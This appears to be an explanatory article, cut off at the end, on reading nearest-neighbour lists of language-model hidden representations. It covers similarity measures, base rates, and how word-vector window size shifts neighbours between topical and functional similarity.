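# Nearest-neighbour retrieval over hidden representations: what neighbour lists show about a language model at different text scales

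## What a neighbour list is and how it is read

Nearest-neighbour retrieval over hidden representations is a method for finding out what a language model has learned about text. A language model is a neural network that predicts missing or upcoming words. To make each prediction, it turns its input into vectors, which are long lists of numbers that people can't interpret by looking at them. A researcher can instead take one of these vectors, search a large body of text for the passages whose vectors lie closest to it, and read those passages. If the vector comes from a report of a trial and the ten closest passages all concern court cases, the model's vectors group text by subject, at least in that region. If the ten passages share only the fact that each breaks off after a preposition, the vectors there group text by local syntax.

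Researchers first read neighbours this way for word vectors, which give each word in a vocabulary one fixed vector. They later applied the method to networks that compute a new vector for every occurrence of a word. It appeals mainly because it needs no further training and no decision in advance about what to look for. Its drawbacks are that a list depends on several settings, some of them easy to overlook, and that a person reading ten snippets will nearly always find a pattern.

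### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

Before a model processes a text, a program called the tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are common words, punctuation marks and fragments of rarer words. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of research on the internals of neural networks, gives the example of "photoperiodism", which may be split into several tokens. The model computes a vector for each token, so a researcher interested in such a word has to pick one token's vector or average them.

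Each token starts with a vector from a lookup table. A transformer, the network design behind most present language models, then sends these vectors through a stack of layers, 96 of them in GPT-3. Every layer does two jobs. Its attention heads copy information from other token positions into the current one, and its multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position separately. Neither overwrites what was there; both add their output to it. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call the running total the residual stream. Leaving aside a rescaling step, the vector at one token position after layer ℓ is

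h_ℓ = h_0 + (Attn_1 + MLP_1) + (Attn_2 + MLP_2) + … + (Attn_ℓ + MLP_ℓ)

where h_0 is the starting vector and each bracket holds what one layer added.

A hidden representation, also called an "activation" or "hidden state", is the vector a network computes for a piece of text at one of its layers. In a transformer it is usually the residual stream at one token position, so a text of 1,000 tokens in a model with 32 layers has 32,000 hidden representations. Two occurrences of the same word start with the same vector from the embedding table, and their representations diverge as the layers add information from the surrounding text. Ghader and Monz (2019), in *An Intrinsic Nearest Neighbor Analysis of Neural Machine Translation Architectures*, plotted the neighbours of two occurrences of "deregulation" and found a separate set for each.

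### The procedure

1. Choose a model, a layer, and a token or span of tokens in some text. The hidden representation there is the query vector.
2. Choose the texts to search, run them through the same model, and store their vectors, each with the passage it came from. These texts are the searched collection.
3. Compute the similarity between the query vector and every stored vector.
4. Rank the stored vectors by similarity and keep the top k, leaving out the query itself if it belongs to the collection. The result is the neighbour list.
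5. Read the k passages, or label them and count.

The choice in step 2 of which vectors to search determines what a neighbour list can contain. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) point out in *LatentLens* that some older techniques also score, rank and return the top k, but search only the model's own vocabulary table, so they return bare tokens. Searching the vectors of tokens in sentences returns passages instead. Their queries came from image patches in language models that also accept pictures. For a patch that showed part of a building, one neighbour was the token "stories" in a caption about a building with many stories. The caption makes it clear that "stories" means floors, which would be ambiguous from the word alone.

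Storage needs are modest by the standards of the field. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions through each model and stored vectors from eight layers, which took about two hours of GPU time and 26 GB per model. *Retrieval is Enough* (Balasubramanian and Feizi, 2026) used only about 3,900 documents but stored a vector for every token, which produced 26 million vectors per indexed layer.

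The usual score in step 3 is cosine similarity:

cos(q, v) = (q · v) / (‖q‖ ‖v‖)

The numerator is the dot product, q₁v₁ + q₂v₂ + … over all coordinates. The denominator is the product of the two vectors' lengths, where ‖q‖ is the square root of q₁² + q₂² + …. The score is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for vectors at right angles and −1 for opposite ones. Singh (2024), in *Natural Language Processing*, notes that without the division, vector length biases the result. Take the query (1, 1) and the candidates (2, 2) and (9, 0). The dot products are 4 and 9, so (9, 0) ranks first even though (2, 2) points the same way as the query. The cosines are 1 and about 0.71, which puts (2, 2) first. Cosine similarity has its own distortions in trained networks, which is partly why Balasubramanian and Feizi subtract the collection's average vector from every vector before they search.

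Software rarely carries out step 3 as written on large collections. For 100,000 to 10 million stored vectors, Niculae (2026), in *Continuous Representations For Efficient Language Models*, uses approximate search. The software groups the stored vectors into clusters beforehand, finds the clusters whose centres are closest to the query, and searches only those, so the list omits any true neighbour in another cluster.

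No value of k, the number of neighbours in the list, is known to be correct. Ghader and Monz used 10, and *From Associations to Activations* (2026) tried six values from 5 to 200. A short list contains only the closest matches, but one odd passage can change its character. A longer list is more stable but includes more text that barely resembles the query.

In an example from Niculae's talk, a translation model has received the French phrase "sous les pavés la plage" and has produced "under the" so far. The closest stored context in its neighbour list, at a distance of 0.1 (smaller means closer), is a partial translation of a sentence about sand that stabilises interlocking paving, cut off just before the word "paving". The other two, at 0.8 and 0.9, both stop just before "cobblestones". All three have "pavés" in the French source and stop right before an English word for it. Either similarity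 could explain why they were retrieved, and we can't tell which from these three passages. The jump in distance from 0.1 to 0.8 matters as much as the passages, because a top-k search always returns k items, however far away the later ones are.

### Three kinds of scale, and depth

"Scale", meaning the amount of text behind a vector, can refer to three different quantities, and a finding about one does not carry over to the others.

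In word-vector methods, the training window is the number of words on each side of a word that are counted as its context during training. According to Goldberg (2015), in *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing*, large windows tend to group "dog" with "bark" and "leash", while small ones tend to group "Poodle" with "Pitbull" and "Rottweiler". The large-window grouping reflects topical similarity, which holds between items that occur in texts on the same subject. The small-window grouping reflects functional similarity, which holds between items that can fill the same role in a sentence. The window is not used after training, and each word keeps one vector wherever it appears.

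Context length is the number of preceding tokens a model has available when it computes a hidden representation. Researchers can shorten it by giving the model less text, and so separate the contribution of nearby words from that of distant ones. In models that generate text from left to right, each position draws only on itself and earlier positions. *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) points out that the last position is therefore the only one with access to the whole input. In models that fill in gaps, such as BERT, each position draws on the text on both sides.

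The context behind a stored vector can be much longer or shorter than the snippet a reader sees. Balasubramanian and Feizi cut their documents into chunks of 1,024 tokens. The first token of a chunk has no context and the last has 1,023 tokens of it, yet both go into the same index. With each vector they store a snippet of up to 64 tokens on either side. For a token late in a chunk, the text that made it a close match to the query may lie hundreds of tokens before the snippet begins. The model they studied works from left to right, so the right half of the snippet had no influence on the vector. If a reader finds the common theme in that half, the vector may reflect a prediction of that text, but not the text itself.

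The pooled span is the stretch of text over which a researcher averages token vectors into one. Balasubramanian and Feizi average over all the tokens in a passage to find its main concepts, reasoning that concepts present throughout will stand out in the mean. Instead of averaging, *Explaining and Improving Model Behavior with k Nearest Neighbor Representations* (2020) used the vector of a single marker token that BERT-type models place at the start of their input; averaging over the sequence also helped, but less. Pooled span and context length vary independently. A researcher might average over a ten-token phrase in which every token had a thousand tokens of context before it, or over a whole page whose sentences went through the model one at a time.

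Depth, the choice of layer, is a fourth setting. The architecture does not tie early layers to words or late layers to documents. Attention heads at any layer read from all preceding positions, as *Language Models Are Capable of Metacognitive Monitoring and Control* (2025) describes, so even the first layer can bring in a word from 900 tokens back. Vectors from deeper layers are the result of more computation. Deeper layers may in practice rely more on distant text, but this has to be measured in each model.

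In *ExBERT*, Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann (2019) show that the neighbour list for the same text can change from layer to layer. They took a sentence about a girl who runs to a pub "to escape the din of her city", masked the word "escape", and searched a labelled copy of *The Wizard of Oz* for the 50 nearest neighbours of BERT's vector at the masked position. At layer 1 the matches were mostly punctuation and determiners (words like "the"). Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and from layer 6 verbs were the most common matches, though some later layers shifted towards prepositions. At the output BERT predicted a verb, and its guesses for the missing word included "see" and "hear".

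A search can also cover several layers at once. Krojer and colleagues pooled the text vectors they had stored from eight layers, and found that vectors for image patches at the input and in early layers best matched text vectors from the middle of the model, around layers 8 to 16.

### From a reading to a number

Readers can avoid seeing false patterns in a neighbour list by counting labels. They label every item in the searched collection for the property of interest, then compare the share of neighbours whose label matches the query's with the base rate, which is the share of the whole collection that carries that label. A random list would match the base rate on average, so only the excess over it is evidence of grouping.

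The layer-1 list in *ExBERT*, for example, matches a missing verb with punctuation marks and determiners. These are the most common tokens in English, so a vector with no grammatical information would return much the same list. The list is therefore weak evidence that the model groups missing verbs with punctuation. Hoover and colleagues conclude that the missing verb's vector encodes no meaningful linguistic information at that layer.

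In an invented example, the query is a noun in a text about medicine, and k is 10. Six of the neighbours come from texts about medicine, which make up 5% of the collection. Four are nouns, which make up 30% of the collection.

| | Topic: medicine | Part of speech: noun |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours that match the query | 6 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Base rate | 5% | 30% |
| Matches expected in a random list of ten | 0.5 | 3 |
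| Share divided by base rate | 12 | 1.3 |
| Chance that a random list does at least as well | about 3 in a million | about 35% |

Given the base rates, six topic matches would almost never occur by chance, whereas more than a third of random lists would contain four or more nouns. The last row uses the binomial distribution. If each of k independent draws matches with probability p, the chance of at least m matches is the sum of C(k, i) pⁱ (1 − p)ᵏ⁻ⁱ for i from m to k, where C(k, i) is the number of ways to choose i items from k.

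Dividing by the base rate favours rare labels. A list made up entirely of nouns would score only 3.3, because the base rate for nouns is 30%, whereas a list entirely on the same topic would score 20, because the base rate for topic is 5%. A fairer measure divides the list's rise above the base rate by the largest rise possible. Topic still scores much higher on this measure, at (0.60 − 0.05) / 0.95, or 58%, compared with (0.40 − 0.30) / 0.70, or 14%, for part of speech.

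Even the topic result needs caution, because the calculation treats the neighbours as independent draws and they often aren't. If all six medical passages come from one textbook chapter, they may amount to little more than a single observation, and "3 in a million" is far too low. The usual remedy is to average over many queries and limit how many neighbours one document can supply. The base rate must also come from the collection being searched. In a hospital archive where 60% of the text is about medicine, six out of ten is the number expected by chance.

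Ghader and Monz turned neighbour lists into numbers. They took the ten nearest neighbours of each word occurrence and counted how many WordNet, a database of word relations, lists as a synonym, an antonym, or a broader or narrower term of the word. In English-to-German translation, the share was 67% for a transformer and 24% for an older recurrent network. A randomly chosen word would seldom qualify, so the base rate is presumably close to zero, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap between the two networks. Ghader and Monz suggest that the transformer's vectors may hold more word meaning, or that the recurrent network's vectors hold additional information that pulls in other neighbours.

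### What a list is evidence for

If the share of neighbours that match the query on a property such as topic is well above the base rate, that could support three different claims: that the vector contains the property, that the property dominates similarity between vectors, and that the model uses it.

A vector contains a property if some procedure can recover the property from the vector alone. The standard procedure is a probe, a simple classifier trained to read a labelled property from hidden representations. Like neighbour lists, probes need a baseline. Barez and colleagues recommend a control task, which trains a second probe on random labels. The difference between the two accuracies indicates how much of the first probe's success comes from the vectors rather than from its own capacity to memorise. A neighbour list is in effect a crude probe. If the neighbours' topics match the query's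 topic over many queries, a reader could guess the topic of a new text from its neighbours, so the vectors must contain topic or something correlated with it.

A neighbour list most directly measures which properties dominate the vectors. Cosine similarity adds up agreement over all coordinates, so a property that accounts for much of the variation among the vectors decides the ranking, and a fainter one has little effect. A list can therefore support the claim that a vector contains a property but cannot refute it. The four nouns in the invented example do not show that part of speech is missing, since a probe might recover it every time.

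A network can make full use of a property that explains little of the variance in its representations. *Representation biases* (Lampinen, Chan and colleagues, 2025) describes a small network that learned to answer two yes-or-no questions about the same input, one easy (a linear function of the input) and one hard (a highly nonlinear function). It answered both perfectly on new inputs, yet in the last layer before the answers, the easy property explained over 50% of the variance and the hard one about 5%. The paper does not include neighbour lists, but in its plot of the main directions of variation, the inputs clustered by the easy property with no clear order by the hard one, so a neighbour list from that layer would very probably sort by the easy property too. The gap narrowed when the network learned the hard task first, so what dominates similarity partly reflects the order in which a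 network learned things. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (2024), which reports the original experiments, warns that many standard analyses favour high-variance properties in this way.

A property can also be easy to recover even though the system doesn't use it. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) gives an example from human vision, where researchers can decode an object's category from activity across broad parts of the visual system, but only some of that activity predicts how people categorise the object. In a neural network, information from an earlier step may remain even though no later step uses it.

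A neighbour list cannot show that a model uses the information in a representation, because showing use requires an intervention. In activation patching, a researcher runs the model on one input, swaps in a hidden representation from another input, and checks whether the output changes. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) applied probes and patching to vision models that count objects. In the final layer, probes read the count accurately from the vectors of the image patches that showed the objects, but replacing those vectors no longer affected the answer. In the middle layers, patching changed the answer although probes recovered little about the count. The gap between what can be recovered and what affects the output also varies between language models. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) used a probe-like method to recover a concept's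 parent category from directions in the representations, and tested whether the same directions also steer the model's word predictions. For Llama 3.1 8B, recovery and steering both scored relatively high. For Qwen3 14B, recovery was often reasonable, but the directions had only weak control over the predictions.

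## Window size and the neighbours of word vectors, to 2020

A word vector summarises which other words occur near a word in a large body of text. The linguist Zellig Harris proposed in 1954 that words with similar contexts tend to have similar meanings. Word-vector methods apply this idea by giving similar vectors to words that often occur near the same words. The training window is the span of text that counts as near, and it strongly affects which words have neighbouring vectors.

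### How the window enters the calculation

One family of methods works by counting. Lebret and Collobert (2014), in *Rehabilitation of Count-based Models for Word Vector Representations*, build a table with a row for every word and a column for every context word. The entry in row w and column c is

p(c | w) = n(c, w) / Σ n(c′, w)

where n(c, w) is the number of times c falls inside the window around w, and the sum runs over all context words c′. Two words are neighbours if their rows are alike. Lebret and Collobert measure this with the Hellinger distance, which takes the square root of every entry before it compares two rows. The square-rooted rows all have length 1, and the squared distance between two of them works out as 1 minus their cosine, so the ranking is the one cosine similarity would give.

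The other family learns by prediction. Its best-known member is skip-gram with negative sampling, one of two algorithms in the word2vec software. As Levy and Goldberg (2014), in *Dependency-Based Word Embeddings*, set it out, every word w has a vector v_w and every context c has a vector v_c, usually with a few hundred coordinates. The modelled probability that a pair came from real text is

σ(v_w · v_c) = 1 / (1 + e^(−v_w · v_c))

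Training adjusts the vectors to maximise

Σ log σ(v_w · v_c) over observed pairs + Σ log σ(−v_w · v_c) over random pairs

The second sum prevents a trivial solution in which all the vectors are identical and very long. Training then moves words that share contexts towards the same context vectors, and so towards each other. That last step is an intuition for which Levy and Goldberg note they had found no formal proof. Word2vec's second algorithm, continuous bag of words (CBOW), works in the opposite direction, predicting the middle word from the average of the context vectors.

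In all of these methods, the window only determines which word pairs the method uses. In Levy and Goldberg's example sentence, "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", a window of 1 yields ten pairs: Australian–scientist, scientist–discovers, discovers–star, star–with and with–telescope, each in both directions. A window of 5 covers the whole sentence from any position, so each of the six words pairs with the other five, giving 30 pairs.

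Now add an invented second sentence, "Danish astronomer discovers comet through binoculars", and use the raw counts as vectors.

| | Window 1 | Window 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Contexts that "scientist" shares with "astronomer" | discovers | discovers |
| Cosine similarity | 0.5 | 0.2 |
| Contexts that "scientist" shares with "telescope" | none | Australian, discovers, star, with |
| Cosine similarity | 0 | 0.8 |

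With the narrow window, "scientist" is closer to "astronomer" than to "telescope", and with the wide window it is closer to "telescope". Two words in the same sentence have almost the same wide window, so occurring together is enough to make them similar. A narrow window holds only the adjacent words, which two words tend to share if they fit the same slot in a sentence. *The Role of Context Types and Dimensionality in Learning Word Embeddings* (Melamud, McClosky and colleagues, 2016) gives "lion" and "cat" as an example of the functional similarity that results from shared slots, and "lion" and "zoo" as an example of topical similarity.

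The grammar of English strengthens the effect. Peirsman, Heylen and Geeraerts point out in *Size Matters. Tight and Loose Context Definitions in English Word Space Models* that with one word on each side, a noun's contexts are mostly adjectives and verbs, and most are grammatically related to the noun. With five words on each side, the contexts also include other nouns, and most of the context words share only a topic with the noun. Goldberg describes the extreme case, where all the other words in a document count as context. This is in effect a very large window, and it gives similar vectors to words that one would expect to find in the same documents.

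The nominal window size can mislead, however. For each word, word2vec draws the actual window at random between 1 and the chosen maximum L. Lison and Kutuzov (2017), in *Redefining Context Windows for Word Embedding Models*, show that a context word at distance d therefore counts with probability

(L − d + 1) / L

With L = 5, an adjacent word always counts and a word five places away counts one time in five, so the average window is 3. The software can also delete very frequent words before it extracts the pairs, which brings distant words closer together and widens the window again. Ri and Tsuruoka (2020), in *Revisiting the Context Window for Cross-lingual Word Embeddings*, avoided both complications by extracting the pairs from fixed windows before thinning out the frequent words.

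### Neighbours under narrow and wide windows

Lebret and Collobert counted words in an English Wikipedia corpus of about 1.6 billion words and listed the five nearest neighbours of two rare words. Ri and Tsuruoka trained skip-gram vectors on five million Wikipedia sentences and listed the five nearest neighbours of "words" and "typological". Both papers list neighbours for each query at window sizes of 1 and 10.

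| Query | Window 1 | Window 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Baikal | Mälaren, Titicaca, Balaton, Ladoga, Ilmen | lake, Siberia, Amur, basin, Volga |
| special-need | at-risk, school-age, low-income, hearing-impaired, grade-school | preschool, kindergarten, teachers, schools, vocational |
| words | phrases, loanwords, morphemes, verses, phonemes | word, phrases, phrase, ungrammatical, homographs |
| typological | synchronic, mechanistic, numerological, architectonic, dialectical | totemism, typology, categorizations, dialectology, fusional |

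With the narrow window, all five neighbours of "Baikal" are lakes, in places as far apart as Sweden and the Andes, probably because the word "Lake" often comes directly before each name. With the wide window, the neighbours include "lake" itself, Siberia and two Russian rivers. One of them, the Volga, is thousands of kilometres from Lake Baikal, but both names appear in texts on Russian geography.

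With a narrow window, the neighbours of "typological" are adjectives in "-ic" and "-ical" from largely unrelated fields, such as numerology and architecture, while with a wide window they are mostly nouns, several of them from linguistics. The two lists don't always differ this much. "Phrases" is in both lists for "words", and the narrow-window neighbours of "special-need" nearly all describe schoolchildren, so they share a topic as well as a grammatical form. Lebret and Collobert emphasise the form, noting that these are all two-word compounds.

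The researchers picked these four queries as illustrations, and Levy and Goldberg report that many words have similar neighbours whatever the context. For example, Superman, Catwoman and Aquaman were among the five nearest neighbours of "Batman" in all three of their models. Superheroes occur in the same stories and fill the same roles in sentences, so their names are similar in both topic and function.

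### Contexts taken from grammar

A narrow window captures grammatical relations only between words that are close together. Levy and Goldberg replaced the window with a dependency parser, a program that links each word in a sentence to the words it depends on, and used the linked words as contexts. In "Australian scientist discovers star with telescope", the contexts of "discovers" are its subject "scientist", its object "star", and "telescope", which is linked through the preposition "with". A window of 2 would miss "telescope" and include "Australian", which has no direct relation to the verb.

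Dependency contexts also label the grammatical relation between words. A window gives "scientist" and "star" the same context, "discovers", which makes their vectors more similar. With dependencies, "scientist" has the context "subject of discovers" and "star" has "object of discovers", so the verb no longer gives them a shared context.

Levy and Goldberg trained three skip-gram models on English Wikipedia, one with a window of 5, one with a window of 2 and one with dependency contexts, and listed each query's five nearest neighbours.

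| Query | Window 5 | Window 2 | Dependencies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hogwarts | dumbledore, hallows, half-blood, malfoy, snape | evernight, sunnydale, garderobe, blandings, collinwood | sunnydale, collinwood, calarts, greendale, millfield |
| Florida | gainesville, fla, jacksonville, tampa, lauderdale | fla, alabama, gainesville, tallahassee, texas | texas, louisiana, georgia, california, carolina |
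| Turing | nondeterministic, non-deterministic, computability, deterministic, finite-state | non-deterministic, finite-state, nondeterministic, buchi, primality | pauling, hotelling, heting, lessing, hamming |

With the window of 5, the neighbours of Hogwarts, the school in the Harry Potter books, are characters and words from the books' titles. With dependency contexts, they are other schools, real and fictional. Florida's neighbours change from its own cities to other US states, and Turing's change from computing theory terms to surnames.

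The window of 2 has no consistent position between the other two. Its list for Hogwarts shares two names with the dependency list, its list for Florida mixes cities with states, and its list for Turing is still about computing. The window size at which functional similarity starts to dominate evidently depends on the word.

The five surnames nearest "Turing" all end in "ing". They include the scientists Pauling, Hotelling and Hamming, but a shared profession may not fully explain the list. Levy and Goldberg suspect that the part-of-speech tagger sometimes mistook such names for verb forms, which would have given them similar contexts. Profession probably mattered too, because mathematicians whose names lack the ending appeared further down the list, though nobody could tell this from the top five alone.

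Skip-gram keeps a vector for every context, so Levy and Goldberg could also look up which contexts had the highest dot product with a word. For Hogwarts these included "students at" and "educated at", which explains why its neighbours were other schools. For "Batman" and "dancing" the top contexts were mostly conjunctions, as in "Batman and Superman" or "singing and dancing". People tend to join words of the same kind with "and", so conjunctions may account for much of the functional similarity. None of the six words they examined had subjects or objects of verbs among its top contexts, though one might have expected these to matter most.

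Melamud and colleagues used a more extreme kind of context, the words that a language model predicted could fill a word's position. For "love" in "I love my job", these might be "quit", "love", "hate" and "lost". With vectors trained on these contexts, the nearest neighbours of "playing" were "singing", "rehearsing", "performing", "composing" and "running", all in the same verb form. With a window of 10, they were "played", "play", "plays", "professionally" and "player".

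To check that their lists were typical, Levy and Goldberg used WordSim353, a set of word pairs that other researchers had divided into similar pairs and pairs that were related but not similar. They ranked the pairs by cosine similarity and measured how well the ranking placed similar pairs above related ones. The dependency model did this best, followed by the model with a window of 2 and then the one with a window of 5. A second set of word pairs showed a similar trend.

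Words can be functionally similar without being synonyms. In *What's in Your Embedding, And How It Predicts Task Performance* (2018), Rogers, Hosur Ananthakrishna and Rumshisky took 60 published models, extracted the 1,000 nearest neighbours of 908 words from each, and labelled the relations automatically with the help of dictionaries. Dependency contexts did not produce more synonyms than a plain window of 2. Models had more synonyms among their neighbours when their contexts carried no labels for position or grammatical role. This doesn't contradict Levy and Goldberg, since Texas is not a synonym of Florida. Rogers and colleagues also left proper nouns out of their queries, while the three clearest examples in the 2014 lists are all proper nouns.

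### Tests over thousands of words

If narrow windows group words by the slot they fill, neighbours should share a part of speech more often when the window is narrow. Bansal, Gimpel and Livescu (2014), in *Tailoring Continuous Word Representations for Dependency Parsing*, tested this by sorting skip-gram vectors into 1,000 clusters and giving each cluster its best-fitting part of speech. This labelled 86.6% of words correctly for a window of 1, 85.8% for 2, 81.1% for 5 and 71.5% for 10. One narrow-window cluster contained "his", "your", "her" and "its", while one from the window of 10 contained "takeoff", "altitude", "airplane" and "flown".

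In *Syntactic Interchangeability in Word Embedding Models*, Hershcovich, Toledo and colleagues (2019) trained CBOW and skip-gram models on English Wikipedia with every window size from 1 to 15. For each query word, they took up to ten nearest neighbours and counted how many had the same part of speech as the query. The queries were 6,407 nouns, 2,784 adjectives and 1,460 verbs, excluding words that can be more than one part of speech.

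| Query words | CBOW, window 1 | CBOW, window 15 | Skip-gram, window 1 | Skip-gram, window 15 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nouns | 79% | 70% | 78% | 66% |
| Adjectives | 72% | 48% | 66% | 39% |
| Verbs | 55% | 41% | 51% | 41% |

The number of matching neighbours fell steadily as the window grew, with correlations from −0.91 to −0.96. Hershcovich and colleagues give no base rates, and nouns probably make up most of an encyclopedia's vocabulary, so a single cell in the table is hard to interpret. Comparing window sizes is safer, because the vocabulary, and therefore the base rate, hardly changes between columns.

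Most other tests use benchmarks, which are lists of word pairs that people have rated for similarity. The score is the Spearman correlation between the ratings and the cosines, which is 1 if both put the pairs in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. A benchmark uses the same cosines as a neighbour list but mostly compares words that are far outside each other's ten nearest neighbours, so it is less direct evidence about neighbours.

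Melamud and colleagues ran the largest comparison of context types. They trained skip-gram on about 10 billion words, using windows of 1, 5 and 10 words, syntactic dependencies, and guessed substitutes as contexts. On the part of WordSim353 that measures topical relatedness, scores fell as the window narrowed from 10 to 1, and dependencies and substitutes did much worse. Dependencies scored highest on the part that measures functional similarity and on SimLex-999, a benchmark built to measure it. When vectors from two models were joined end to end as input for other language tasks, the best combinations usually paired the window of 10 with a model that captures functional similarity, which suggests that the two kinds of vector hold partly different information.

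Lison and Kutuzov trained 96 skip-gram models on about 4 billion words of news and another 96 on about 700 million words of film and television subtitles. They tried windows of 1, 2, 5 and 10 and varied four other settings. Narrow windows did best on SimLex-999 for both collections. Wide windows usually help with analogy questions such as "Bern is to Switzerland as Paris is to what?" The best window on these questions was 10 for the subtitle models but 2 for the news models.

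Sentence length matters as well, because in many set-ups the window stops at the end of the sentence. The average subtitle sentence has 7.3 words, so a window of 10 rarely reaches its full width. When Lison and Kutuzov let the window extend into neighbouring sentences, average accuracy on the analogies rose from 0.34 to 0.43 for the subtitles, while the SimLex score fell from 0.44 to 0.40. For the news text, with 21.7 words per sentence, neither score changed by more than 0.01. Two researchers who report "a window of 10" may therefore have given their models quite different amounts of context.

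Average results can also stay much the same while the neighbours change. Peirsman and colleagues built count-based vectors from 100 million words of British English, with windows from 1 to 10. They looked for words that people associate with a given word among its 100 nearest neighbours. Contrary to their hypothesis, window size made hardly any significant difference overall, but individual pairs moved a great deal. "Soft" came 78 places higher in the list for "hard" with a window of 1 than with a window of 10. "Sea" was the fourth neighbour of "wave" with a window of 10 but was not in the list with a window of 1. The narrow window did better on synonyms and opposites and worse on topical associations, by about the same amount.

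The narrowest window is not always the best for functional similarity. When Peirsman and colleagues sorted concrete nouns into six classes such as birds, fruit and tools, a window of 2 did better than a window of 1. In a phrase like "eat the pear", "the" separates "pear" from "eat", so a window of 1 leaves out one of the most useful clues to what a pear is.

### Why part of speech does not explain the benchmark scores

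Hershcovich and colleagues hoped that the loss of same-part-of-speech neighbours would explain how benchmark scores depend on window size. When the window grew from 2 to 15, CBOW's scores rose on eight of nine benchmarks, by 24% on WordSim353 for example, and fell by 1% on SimLex-999. Skip-gram's scores changed little on most benchmarks, but fell by 20% on SimLex-999 and by 30% on SimVerb-3500, a benchmark of verb pairs.

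Part of speech doesn't explain either pattern. In WordSim353 and two other benchmarks, the pairs that people rated as related share a part of speech significantly more often than the rest. CBOW did better with wide windows on these benchmarks, though it should have done worse. Skip-gram lost most on SimLex-999 and SimVerb-3500, where the two words of every pair have the same part of speech by design, so a preference for matching parts of speech can't help rank the pairs. Hershcovich and colleagues present the contradiction as an open problem and suggest that window size may have other effects that matter here.

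Part of speech is a rough measure of functional similarity, which may be some of the answer. "Titicaca" and "Siberia" are both nouns, but only "Titicaca" can replace "Baikal" in most sentences about a lake. A wider window could push "Titicaca" down the list and "Siberia" up without changing the share of nouns. That would fit skip-gram's falling scores on SimLex-999, but not CBOW's near-constant score there.

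A wider window also yields more training data from the same text. In Lebret and Collobert's table, with the 10,000 most frequent words as contexts, an average word had 297 different contexts for a window of 1 and 1,618 for a window of 10. Wide-window vectors can therefore be better simply because they are built from more data. Ri and Tsuruoka, who matched words across languages by nearest-neighbour search, found that windows of 1 to 3 gave poor translations when the vectors were trained on only a million sentences. They suspected that these windows yielded too few training pairs.

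Wider windows generally improved accuracy in Ri and Tsuruoka's translation test, most clearly for nouns and adjectives, presumably because topics are much the same in every language. But when the foreign vectors came from news text and the English ones from Wikipedia, wider windows made the results worse for rare words, especially in French and Russian. Rare words have few occurrences over which to average out irrelevant context words.

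### Style in the distant words

In the comparisons so far, wide contexts include the narrow ones. Akama, Watanabe and colleagues (2018), in *Unsupervised Learning of Style-sensitive Word Vectors*, separated nearby words from distant ones to capture style, or how something is said rather than what is said. They assumed that style stays constant throughout an utterance. A character who speaks like a samurai does so from the first word to the last, so even words far apart carry information about each other's style, but grammar and word meaning show mainly in adjacent words.

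Akama and colleagues trained CBOW on about 30 million utterances by characters in Japanese fiction, with four choices of context. The first was the usual window of 5, the second was the whole utterance, and the third was only the distant words, those more than five places away. For the fourth, they split each vector into two halves. Nearby context words updated both halves during training, and distant ones updated only the first, so the first half should absorb the style.

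No benchmark for style existed, so they had fifteen people rate each of 1,000 word pairs for similarity of style and used the 399 pairs with clear agreement as the test. The first two columns below show correlations with human ratings, multiplied by 100, and the third shows how many of a word's five nearest neighbours had the same part of speech.

| Vectors | Style | Meaning | Same part of speech |
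|---|---|---|---|
| Nearby words only | 12.1 | 27.8 | 86.3% |
| Whole utterance | 36.6 | 24.0 | 85.3% |
| Distant words only | 56.1 | 15.9 | 59.4% |
| Split vector, style half | 51.3 | 28.9 | 68.3% |
| Split vector, other half | 9.6 | 18.1 | 88.0% |

When Akama and colleagues widened the window to the whole utterance, the style score tripled and the part-of-speech figure barely changed. That figure dropped sharply only when they removed the nearby words, so those words evidently kept the neighbours grammatically alike.

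The two halves of the split vector give very different neighbours for the same word. One query was an old-fashioned Japanese word for "I" that fictional samurai and ninja use. Its nearest neighbours in the style half were forms of an equally old-fashioned verb for "be". In the other half, they were different words for "I", from formal to childish. In a second model, trained on English fan fiction, "hi" was close to "hello", "bye" and "hiya" in the style half, and to "goodbye" and "goodnight" in the other.

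An utterance usually keeps to one topic as well as one style. In the style half, the nearest neighbours of a short form of "Santa Claus" included "reindeer" and "Christmas", and those of the English query "ninja" included "konoha", the name of a village in a popular ninja comic. The style half also scored highest on the meaning benchmark, which Akama and colleagues had not expected. They attribute this to the shared topic within utterances, because the benchmark includes pairs related by topic. As a remedy, they propose adding a still wider context, such as the whole dialogue, in which the topic often stays the same while the style changes with the speaker. Style and topic are also hard to separate in whole texts, since an author's style and subject often go together.

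### A separate model for every window

The window takes effect only in training, so the lists for "Baikal" with windows of 1 and 10 come from two different sets of vectors. Nobody can reduce the context behind the wide-window vectors after training. Rogers and colleagues also warn that two training runs with identical settings can produce noticeably different neighbours, so part of the difference between two lists may not be due to the window.

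Each vector also averages over every use of a word. In Levy and Goldberg's dependency model, the strongest contexts for "Turing" included "machine", "test" and "theorem", and a single vector represents all of these uses as well as the man himself. Unlike the training window of word vectors, a transformer's context length can vary without new training. A wider training window makes a word vector's neighbours more topical, but more preceding text may not have the same effect in a transformer, which can use distant words heavily or not at all, depending on the passage.

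## Searching a text collection by hidden state, 2016 to 2025

Recurrent networks and transformers compute a vector at every position in a text, so the neighbours are passages instead of dictionary words. "Bank" can have neighbours about finance in one sentence and about rivers in another. Unlike a dictionary entry, an occurrence in a text also has a next word. Many language models learn by predicting that word, and it explains a good deal about which passages are neighbours.

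### Patterns in recurrent networks

A recurrent network reads a text one word at a time and keeps a single running vector, which it updates at each step:

h_t = RNN(x_t, h_{t−1})

Here x_t is the vector of the current word and h_{t−1} is the hidden representation from the previous step. The network predicts the next word from h_t, so h_t must contain any information from the text so far that the prediction uses.

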